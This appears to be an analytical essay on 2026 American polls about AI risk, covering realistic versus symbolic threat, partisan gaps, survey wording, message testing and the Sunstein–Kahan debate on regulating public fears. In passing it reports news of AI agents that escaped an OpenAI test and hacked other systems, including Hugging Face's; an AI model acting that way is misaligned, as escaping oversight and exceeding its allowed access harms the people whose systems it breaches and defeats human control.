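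The two pollsters asked about different things, so both could be right. An AI breaking into a company's computers is evidence about security and control, but it is little evidence of whether a chatbot will help someone plan meals or make their job worse. People could reasonably become more worried about losing control of AI and still give Quinnipiac the same answer as before. The best test would have been to ask the same people about several specific harms before and after the news. If only their worry about losing control of AI had risen, that would be good evidence that concern follows events.

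Most of the increase in concern seems to have come before the news from August and September. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent. Semafor had reported the Gallup result by the end of July, so that rise can't be a response to the later news.

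| Survey question | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (McClain and Park) | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |

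Concern changed considerably within age groups even though the overall trend was flat. Between 2023 and 2026, the share more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 but fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. The share of younger adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026. This fits a realistic threat to people at the start of their careers. But Pew's earlier research found that young adults also largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder to come by, so a symbolic threat may have grown at the same time.

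News about the incidents also coincided with other news, so a poll in late September can't separate the effect of a hacking incident from the effect of a nearby data centre. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of respondents had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight. The midterm election campaign was under way, and data centres had become a local issue in many places. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that concern about AI's effects on the environment had grown over the year.

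### The growing gap between the parties

*Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been somewhat more concerned about AI than Democrats in Pew's surveys since 2021, but that by June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 and 51 per cent. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about a more specific threat, that AI would end the human race. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, this concern has risen since 2023 from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals, but has gone from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives.

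Neither kind of threat easily explains this. Liberals and conservatives would both die in an extinction, and a machine might erode the human distinctiveness of both. They also heard about the same incidents. The difference may come from *party identity*, attachment to a political party as part of who one is. Someone who dislikes President Trump may come to dislike a technology that his administration promotes, and a Trump supporter may defend it for the same reason. Neither needs to think that AI endangers their income or values.

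Other polls show that the partisan gap depends on the question. YouGov (2026) found in May that 77 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 76 and 54 per cent in a September survey with a probability sample. The widening from 9 to 22 points may partly reflect the change of pollster, although the figures for Democrats hardly differ. A July survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found almost no partisan gap in the share who thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.

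| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| AI is developing too fast (YouGov) | May 2026 | 77% | 68% |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison) | July 2026 | 85% | 84% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

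The Wisconsin result and YouGov's September result are compatible. Suppose 53 per cent of Democrats call the risks very serious and 32 per cent call them somewhat serious, while 29 per cent of Republicans call them very serious and 55 per cent somewhat serious. A pollster who counts both answers will report 85 per cent of Democrats and 84 per cent of Republicans, while one who counts only "very serious" will report a gap of 24 points. The parties may therefore agree that AI is risky but differ in how strongly they feel about it or how strongly they are willing to say so.

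Differences in experience with AI don't seem to explain the partisan gap. In a panel survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center from June and July 2026, 20 per cent of Democrats and 19 per cent of Republicans reported never using AI.

Realistic threat could also explain the difference between the parties. AI is more dangerous if the government fails to control it, and Democrats have less faith than Republicans that the present government will. CBS News reported that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. People who doubted it were also especially likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs. Republicans also trust businesses more to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup, though the share who do fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year. Two people who read about the same escaped agents could therefore reach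 different conclusions because they trust different institutions, even if neither cares which party shares their view.

Some Republicans may also be weighing one realistic threat against another. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which many Americans, and Trump voters in particular, prioritized staying ahead of countries such as China. A person who thinks AI is dangerous, but thinks a Chinese lead would be more dangerous, may well say that development isn't too fast. Labow found that the parties broadly agreed that the government should prioritize human control of AI and protecting workers, but differed more over the environment and competition with other countries.

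Beliefs about AI's economic effects are also starting to follow party lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. They asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would replace workers or help them. The researchers then used latent class analysis to divide respondents into four groups by these beliefs. People who expected widespread harm preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. More optimistic people preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt. The beliefs lined up with existing political preferences, and the researchers warned that politicians could exploit the divisions.

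All of these beliefs concern tangible goods, so a partisan answer can still be about a realistic threat. The study can't establish whether the beliefs or the party support came first. Voters may support a party because they expect AI to replace workers, or they may expect this because their party's politicians have told them so. The same doubt applies to trust in the government. If an analyst holds trust constant and the partisan gap shrinks, the result will seem to support the realistic explanation, even if people's trust depends entirely on which party is in power.

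Waiting for a change of president wouldn't help much either. If a Democrat took office and Republicans became the more worried party, the cause could be party identity or Republicans' doubts about the new government. Researchers could learn more from an experiment by describing a law that requires independent safety tests for AI and randomly telling people that Democrats proposed it, that Republicans proposed it, or nothing about its sponsor. The description would also state who carries out the tests and what happens to a system that fails, so that people have less reason to guess these details from the party label. If support still changed a great deal with the label, party identity would be the more likely explanation. In a second experiment, researchers could ask how worried people would be about AI if such tests were already in force. If the realistic explanation is correct, this wording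 should narrow the gap between the parties.

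## Reading a published poll

Most people who use polls about AI can't add questions to them or run experiments. They have a press release, a table of percentages and perhaps the questionnaire. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys from North America and Europe and warned that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. An analyst with only the published results can still make six checks:

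1. Who answered, and how did the pollster find them?
2. Did they report a concern, estimate a probability, rate importance or choose a policy?
3. Does the question name a concrete harm?
4. Does it take the danger for granted?
5. Does it offer a middle answer?
6. Does it state what a policy would cost?

The sample comes first because a bad one spoils every question in the poll.

### Who answered

A pollster draws a probability sample by selecting people at random from the population. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and those who do may differ from everyone else in ways the pollster can't correct for. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American polls for Our World in Data, all of which used probability samples. Quinnipiac University called randomly generated telephone numbers, and the other four pollsters used online panels they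 had recruited at random, mostly by post. To warn about opt-in panels, Roser cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its probability panel, 3 per cent agreed.

Careless or joking answers could produce a gap like that, and they distort small percentages most. Suppose a tenth of a panel picks "yes" or "no" at random. A true figure of 3 per cent would then come out at about 8, and a true 73 per cent at about 71. In an opt-in poll, surprising answers from small minorities therefore deserve the most suspicion.

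A poll's published margin of error doesn't cover bias in who takes part. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May through YouGov, which uses an opt-in panel, and gave a margin of 2.7 points. According to its methods note, this figure leaves out any bias in who joins the panel. Probability samples also have errors outside the margin, since many of the people selected refuse to take part. The margin itself depends on how many people answered each question, so that number is worth checking. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults in October but put some questions to only half of them, which raised the margin for those questions from 2 points to 2.8.

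### What respondents had to judge

Three polls in 2026 covered human extinction, and their headline figures range from 27 to 73 per cent. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the October poll. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*.

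| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | How concerned they were that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC News, October | How high the risk of human extinction is from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| Jain, May and June | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
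| Jain, May and June | Which two issues matter most to them | 6% named AI |

The figures don't contradict one another, because people were judging different things. Jain's title treats the low ranking as indifference, which goes too far, because respondents could name only two issues, and someone who fears extinction may still put rent and health care first.

However, the ranking raises doubt about what voters meant by "likely". Of all voters, 27 per cent thought extinction likely, but 25 per cent thought so and did not list AI, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both. So about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely listed AI, hardly more than the 6 per cent among all voters. The others may think nothing can be done, or "likely" may have been an easy way to express unease.

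A pollster can also ask respondents to rate the importance of each item instead of ranking them. In September, AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These ratings show broad approval but not priorities, since respondents could give every goal the top rating.

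### Harms that a question names or assumes

Pollsters who name the same harm can still get different figures. McClain and Park report that 71 per cent of Americans in a Pew survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. Gallup found 79 per cent over the next ten years, and CBS News found 65 per cent with no time limit. Pew's question included a "not sure" option, which 14 per cent chose. All three pollsters named a tangible loss but asked only for a forecast.

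The October poll came closer to measuring perceived threat, because people rated how high the risk of each outcome was. Majorities saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 per cent), eliminate many jobs (65 per cent), leave people unable to make decisions without it (62 per cent) and increase economic inequality (54 per cent). Hacking and job losses are realistic threats. The item about decisions is mixed, because people who can't decide without a machine lose power over their own lives and may also feel less human. None of these items is clearly symbolic, and neither is the one on extinction, so the list can't be used to measure how common symbolic threat is.

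A question takes a danger for granted if none of its answers lets people deny it. CBS News avoided this in May by asking people to say yes or no to whether AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. Seventy-eight per cent said yes to replacing human workers, and the same share to giving the companies more power. But 71 per cent said yes to scientific and medical advances, and 68 per cent to making tasks easier. At least 49 per cent must therefore have said yes to both replacing workers and advancing science. If CBS had asked only about the two unflattering purposes, the public would have looked much more hostile.

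### Middle answers

A middle option changes the headline more than almost any other feature of a question. The table compares general verdicts on AI from 2026.

| Poll | Choice | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| ABC News, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% |
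| ABC News, October | Bad or good for the respondent personally | 49% | Not offered | 50% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | Not offered | 34% |

The Gallup question and the October question about society are the closest pair. If the public held the same views in both months, about 18 points of Gallup's middle group would have answered "bad" if they had no middle option, and about 33 points would have answered "good". The same public could therefore show a majority against AI in one poll and a minority against it in the other. The comparison is rough because the polls were five months apart and "bad for society" isn't quite the same as "more harm than good".

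Roser concludes that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, no matter how pollsters ask. This holds for the questions Roser compared, but the personal question in the October poll produced a tie. People can think AI is bad for the country and still find it useful.

A "not sure" option can also change people's answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 per cent said "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace", 2 per cent "too slowly" and 16 per cent "not sure". In the AP-NORC poll, which Labow reports, 64 per cent said too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right and 8 per cent said too slow. The share who said AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, so that opinion doesn't seem to depend on whether people can say they are unsure.

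### Costs

Support for a rule is more informative if the question states what people would give up for it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters chose careful development to manage potential risks, and two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This is a harder choice than rating safety as important, though "careful" is an attractive word and the question didn't specify how much slower careful development would be. A question about a particular loss, such as a two-year delay to a new medicine, would be a stricter test.

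### Quinnipiac's poll of 30 September 2026

Quinnipiac University released its poll of American adults after warnings about AI agents that had escaped human control. The university normally has live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, so the poll does better on the first check than an opt-in survey would. The table shows what each main item could measure.

| Item | Result | Threat it could pick up |
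|---|---|---|
| Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Realistic, because the good at stake is life |
| More concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, or about autonomous AI agents doing so | 52% humans, 33% agents | Mainly realistic, but "harm" could include a symbolic loss |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% not so much or none | Either |
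| Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Mainly realistic, because of the word "safety" |
| What American AI companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Realistic for "stop", either for "slow down" |

The survival item names a concrete harm and lets people say they aren't concerned at all. It offers no midpoint between "somewhat concerned" and "not so concerned", and the words "could potentially" allow people to express concern even if they think the harm is unlikely. The release's headline combines two answers chosen by nearly equal shares of respondents, so "38 per cent are very concerned" would be equally accurate.

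The comparison between humans and autonomous agents assumes there will be harm. Only 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity, and 12 per cent gave no opinion. Yet 25 per cent had little or no concern about human survival. Since 85 per cent chose one of the two dangers, at least 10 per cent of the sample must be in both groups. Some of them may have had a lesser harm in mind, and others may have picked the more likely of two dangers they didn't expect.

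The 33 per cent is also easy to misread as the share of people who worry about autonomous AI. It excludes people who worry about autonomous AI but worry even slightly more about human misuse. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same month that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Quinnipiac question measured how many people chose each danger, not how much more it worried them, so it doesn't show that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse by people, as a Quinnipiac dean said.

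The comparison does show whom people blame. The 52 per cent see other people as the more worrying outgroup, while the 33 per cent see the machines that way. But most of the 33 per cent may have been thinking of an agent that attacks a power station, not of a threat to human distinctiveness.

The 86 per cent figure shows very wide support for safety standards, but little about what people would give up for them. Although the question included the words "even if it slows down AI development", 77 per cent of respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most people wanted the delay anyway. The published figures imply that between 9 and 23 per cent of the sample supported the standards without also choosing to slow down or stop. Delay was likely to be a real sacrifice only for these people.

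Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, and the option to stop included a reason, that safety can't yet be evaluated. A novelist who wants AI development to stop because AI devalues writing has no option that states her reason. She would probably still choose "stop", and the poll would record her as a supporter of safety evaluations.

### Does "concerned" mean "believes there is a risk"?

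Roser interprets the 73 per cent as the share of Americans who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten human survival. This is a natural reading, because people are rarely concerned about something they think impossible. But a "concerned" respondent could put the risk at 50 per cent or at 1 per cent, since even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying is enough to concern a reasonable person.

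Roser's reading holds only if "a risk" means any chance above zero and respondents were answering about human survival rather than expressing a general dislike of AI. If "a risk" means a substantial chance, the October poll, in which 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of extinction, is a better guide.

If "a risk" means any chance at all, 73 per cent may be too low, because some of the 25 per cent with little or no concern probably also think extinction possible. A person who puts the chance at one in ten thousand could well answer "not so concerned". The figure may also overstate how many people believe the risk is large.

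An invented population shows how the three polls could fit together:

| Share of people | Their estimate of the chance of extinction | Call it likely | Call it a high risk | Are concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | More than 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6% | About 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | About 1% | No | No | Yes |
| 27% | Practically zero | No | No | No |

This population would produce all three headline figures of 27, 33 and 73 per cent. The figures would be the same if the third group instead put the chance at one in a million and called themselves concerned because they dislike AI, so readers can't use the published results to tell the two populations apart.

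### How one question can absorb both threats

Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The question doesn't mention a specific loss, so the translator and the cabinetmaker can both answer "more concerned than excited". So can someone who has read a frightening article about extinction, though the words "daily life" may make people think of chatbots rather than catastrophes.

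The question also combines two feelings into one comparison. A person with mild concern and no excitement counts as "more concerned", while a person who is extremely concerned and extremely excited counts as "equally". Somebody who has hardly thought about AI may also choose "equally". When Quinnipiac University Poll asked about the feelings separately in March, 80 per cent were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 per cent were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15 per cent felt both. The 52 per cent in Pew's survey is the share of people who were more concerned than excited, which can rise because people become less excited about AI as well as because they become more worried.

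Pew's question about jobs in the same survey doesn't show how much of the concern is realistic. If 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 71 per cent expected fewer jobs, the share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 23 to 52 per cent. A table that broke down one question by the other would give the exact figure, but it wouldn't show that people were concerned because of jobs.

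Gallup's *AI* reports a 2025 survey that used another form of question, in which respondents chose between two descriptions of AI. Forty-nine per cent chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives and society. Another 49 per cent chose the description that AI is very different from earlier technologies and "threatens to harm humans and society".

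Each description combines a claim about novelty with a claim about harm. Someone who thinks AI is entirely new and beneficial has no suitable answer, and neither does someone who thinks it is one more harmful technology. Respondents may also take "harm humans and society" to mean a realistic threat, such as layoffs, or a symbolic one, such as a society that no longer values human judgement. An even split therefore doesn't mean that half of Americans perceive a symbolic threat, or that half perceive a realistic one.

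Another question in the same survey was closer to human distinctiveness. Fifty-nine per cent thought AI would reduce the need for humans to perform important or creative tasks, while 38 per cent thought it would mostly take over mundane tasks and free people for better work. But respondents were again making a forecast, so a painter who agrees with the majority may fear for her sales or for the meaning of painting, or she may not be worried.

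### Motives, and three questions worth adding

A headline percentage can't show why people gave an answer. The same 73 or 52 per cent could reflect realistic threat, symbolic threat, party identity or any mix of them. Support for a policy doesn't reveal the motive either, since people can want the same safety law for different reasons.

Interviews give some idea of the concerns behind the percentages. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, quotes a truck driver in Minnesota who worried mainly about job losses, including his own, and then brought up the killer robots in the film *Terminator*. A science teacher in Utah objected to the race with China and wished Americans could be "more human about it". The truck driver named two realistic threats, while the teacher's remark could be about values, people getting hurt,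 or both. Both could have said that AI is developing too fast, but two interviews can't show how common either view is.

Three additional questions would help without making a poll much longer. One would ask everyone who answers the item on survival, "What do you think is the chance that AI will kill all or nearly all people within the next 50 years?" The answers could be "no chance", "less than 1 in 1,000", "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100", "1 to 10 per cent", "10 to 50 per cent", "more than 50 per cent" and "don't know". The small categories matter because a scale that started at 10 per cent would push people towards higher estimates. Pollsters could then see how many of the 73 per cent see a remote possibility and how many see a serious danger.

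Pollsters could ask another question only of people who say they are concerned: "Suppose AI never cost anyone their income, health, safety or control over their life. Would you still be concerned about it?" A yes would suggest a symbolic concern. If 52 per cent of 2,000 respondents were concerned, about 1,040 people would answer, and the result would have a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. It would only roughly estimate how many people have a symbolic concern, because some would reject the premise and others would say yes because they dislike AI in general.

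The easiest addition is one more row in a list of risks that a pollster already uses. People could rate the risk of "people losing their sense of what makes human beings special" alongside hacking and job losses. The pollster should publish how answers to the new row relate to answers about jobs and to overall concern. If nearly everyone who rates the new risk as high also rates job losses as high, the poll will have found few people whose concern is purely symbolic.

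## Using the answer in risk communication and policy

Knowing which kind of threat people perceive would help a government decide how to respond. Facts about how likely a harm is, and safeguards that make it less likely, can address concerns about a realistic threat. They may do nothing about a symbolic one, because a person who finds it degrading for a machine to judge people wants a decision about where humans keep a role, and her objection doesn't come from a mistake about probabilities.

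### Matching the response to the concern

Job loss shows the difference between realistic and symbolic threat most clearly. Suppose a publisher replaces a translator with a program, and the government pays her full salary until she retires. The threat to her income is gone, but clients no longer call her for advice, and nobody needs the skill she spent years acquiring. Retraining would restore her standing as well as her pay only if it led to work that people respect.

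Many workers seem to fear losing dignity as well as pay. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that focus group participants often talked about respect and replaceability when discussing AI and jobs. They conclude that worry about work is tied to personal value and dignity as well as salary. They also point out that Americans were worried when unemployment was only 4.2 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because people can fear layoffs that haven't started.

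Income support may still help with standing indirectly. In the work-values survey, status-driven workers would have quit for the lowest guaranteed income, perhaps because they expected to find recognition elsewhere. But a government can't assume everyone would find it.

| Concern | A response that could answer it | A response that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A translator expects to lose her income. | Income support, or notice of layoffs long enough to find other work | Her name on the covers of the books she has translated |
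| A translator feels that her craft counts for less. | Contracts that give a human translator the final say over the text | Income support |
| A patient fears that an AI system will miss his tumour. | Independent tests and published error rates | A doctor who signs the system's report without reading it |
| A patient finds it humiliating to learn from a machine that he has cancer. | A right to hear the diagnosis from a doctor | Published error rates |

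Addressing either realistic or symbolic threat can make the other worse. A hospital might try to reassure patients by announcing that its AI system finds more tumours than its doctors do. This answers the fear of a missed tumour, but it also gives people who mind machines overtaking humans another example of it. Safeguards can have the same effect. An AI system that checks every dose a nurse prepares may save lives, but it may also make the nurse feel that nobody trusts her judgement any more. During the pandemic, the two threats were associated with opposite attitudes to social distancing, so people who are concerned about AI may not all welcome the same measure.

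Advertising the benefits of AI doesn't replace either kind of response. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in the spring of 2021 about uses such as medical diagnosis, automated work and weapons. People who expected more benefit from AI supported its use more, but expected benefit did not drive their views on how to govern it. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the pattern may have changed. If it still holds, a company can win customers by showing how its product benefits them and still leave the demand for rules as strong as before.

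### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some researchers fear that warning the public about human extinction from AI draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read about its present effects on society, and some read about its possible benefits.

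The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. In every condition, people worried much more about present harms than existential ones.

With a sample this large, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a big loss of concern. Comparing two groups of 900 people, for example, gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. However, the participants only read a few headlines once and then rated their concern. Distraction could still happen in newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time, whereas a participant can rate every issue as highly concerning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but as leaving open the effects on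 institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

The experiments also don't show whether realistic or symbolic threats worry people more, because present harms can be as tangible as extinction. The headlines differed mainly in the timing, size and certainty of the harm.

### The argument for concrete messages

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should stop leading with extinction and talk about jobs, children and relationships instead. In their view, three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to create a public movement by November 2025. They offer three psychological reasons:

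- People avoid reminders of their own death and defend themselves against them.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid progress in AI feel unrealistic to them.
- People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

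An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages directly, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly, with existential risk last.

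This method, maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), is good at ranking messages but can't show whether any of them works. Respondents pick the most and least compelling message in each question, so some messages would have finished at the bottom even if all 18 had alarmed everybody. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the overall score for mental health.

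Hoes and Gilardi also found that present harms concern people more than existential ones, which supports part of the argument. But in their study, headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that most people shut such messages out. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms operate for AI.

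The experiments also suggest that warnings about extinction don't reduce concern about jobs, which removes one reason for replacing catastrophic messages with concrete ones. The remaining reason to choose between them is that a campaign has limited time and money and should spend them on whatever moves people most. That may be right, but neither project measured what people did afterwards. The focus groups give some reason to doubt that even concern about jobs leads to political action, because participants who cared a great deal about employment rarely connected it with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

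Campaigners who fear a catastrophe might also succeed on jobs and still do nothing about catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a "spillover", in which a government that responds to the chatbot suicides requires safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, and the same institutions later deal with greater dangers. They admit that the government might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. The outcome would depend on whether campaigners and policymakers connect each harm to broader rules.

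Extinction is a realistic threat, and a message about jobs can evoke either realistic or symbolic threat, so the labels "concrete" and "catastrophic" don't correspond to "realistic" and "symbolic". None of the six themes was purely symbolic, so we can't tell from the test whether jobs came first because people fear for their wages or fear no longer being needed.

### "Dehumanization" in the 2026 dial tests

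A more recent project did include a message that sounds symbolic. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* describes focus groups the firm held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which phrases they like.

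The firm recommends a story that begins with current problems. It lists "dehumanization" as one of these, along with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. Next, the story moves to the agents that escaped from an OpenAI test and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. It then covers possible catastrophes and ends with government action.

In the July groups, the script included the claim that AI is making people dumber. This did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. In August, the firm replaced it with "AI is dehumanizing", which scored much better, and slightly more so with liberals than conservatives.

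The case for taking catastrophe seriously changed as well. In July, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August, the script instead used the story of the escaped agents, which most participants hadn't heard. Many were horrified, and catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering now seemed plausible.

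This fits the theory behind the concrete-message argument better than the advice drawn from it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. By that reasoning, extinction was a weak theme in 2025 partly because nothing like it had happened. An incident that people can picture may make a warning about catastrophe concrete, and a campaign can then use both the incident and the warning.

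The dial tests are weak evidence, though. Engagious is a commercial message-testing firm, and its summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. Focus groups are small, and people in them influence one another. The firm also changed several parts of the script between rounds. The August version told the story of the escaped agents, called AI dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. Without random assignment, we can't tell how much each change contributed, or whether the August groups were easier to persuade.

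It is also unclear what participants understood by "dehumanizing". One may have thought that AI blurs the line between people and machines, which would be a human distinctiveness threat. Another may have remembered spending an hour on the phone with a chatbot, unable to cancel a payment. The comparison with "dumber" doesn't help much, because only "dumber" insults the listener.

Politicians combine the two threats too. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal limits on state AI laws. The survey asked voters about quotations from well-known people without naming the speakers. Forty-four per cent agreed with a quotation in which Senator Josh Hawley said that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth", is installing a powerful elite and is undermining cherished ideals.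 Liberty and power are tangible goods in the sense used here, while worth and ideals are symbolic, so agreement with the whole quotation can't show which of them people feared for.

The Engagious story ends with six government measures: official safety tests, compulsory incident reports, a switch to turn off AI in a crisis, stricter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres. Participants supported these measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which is consistent with the very wide support for safety standards in polls. But none of the six would directly keep a human in any role or replace anyone's wage. If the campaign succeeded and every measure became law, a person who joined because they found AI dehumanizing could be just as concerned as before.

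### Should symbolic concerns count in risk policy?

Whether a government should respond to such a person at all is part of an older dispute about public fears. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people often misjudge risks because they rely on mental shortcuts. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is, and grow more extreme when they talk to people who agree with them. He proposed giving more authority to experts who are insulated from politics and compare the costs and benefits of a rule.

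The strongest reason for this view is that mistaken fears hurt people. A government that spends money on a small danger because it is vivid has less to spend on a larger one, and people die who could have been saved. Sunstein also denied that ignoring mistaken fears is undemocratic. People would presumably give up these fears if they had time to study the evidence, so experts who ignore the fears are doing what those people would want on reflection.

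Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that this view misunderstands the nature of many fears. They describe *cultural cognition*, a tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit one's idea of a good society. For example, people who want more equality tend to see nuclear power as dangerous, while those who favour hierarchy or individual freedom tend to see it as safe. If fears express values, experts who overrule them keep citizens' views about how to live, as well as their mistakes, out of the law.

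The argument is most persuasive where no calculation could settle the matter. Kahan argues in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that nuclear power troubles some people partly because leaving toxic waste to later generations would reflect badly on us. Telling them how likely those generations are to find a solution doesn't address that concern. Experts may know far more about the size of a risk, but they have no special insight into which values the law should express.

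Kahan also doubts that information makes feelings less important. He and his colleagues asked people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. About 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, yet close to 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings played a larger part in opinions among people who already knew something about it, and among those given information during the experiment, than among people who knew little. Kahan says one study can't settle the matter. If the same is true of AI, a public information campaign could increase disagreement even as it informs people.

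Some evidence connects this theory to AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualism, egalitarianism, general dislike of risk and techno-scepticism were important influences on attitudes to AI. But techno-scepticism includes discomfort with new technology, so one would expect it to predict discomfort with AI. Their model also assumed that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse.

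In his published answer, Sunstein argued that cultural cognition is a form of faulty reasoning, not an alternative to it. People believe what those around them believe, and they let their moral commitments influence their judgement of facts, so a whole community can share a mistake. He maintained that a democracy should respond to its citizens' values but not to their blunders, including false beliefs about danger that come from those values.

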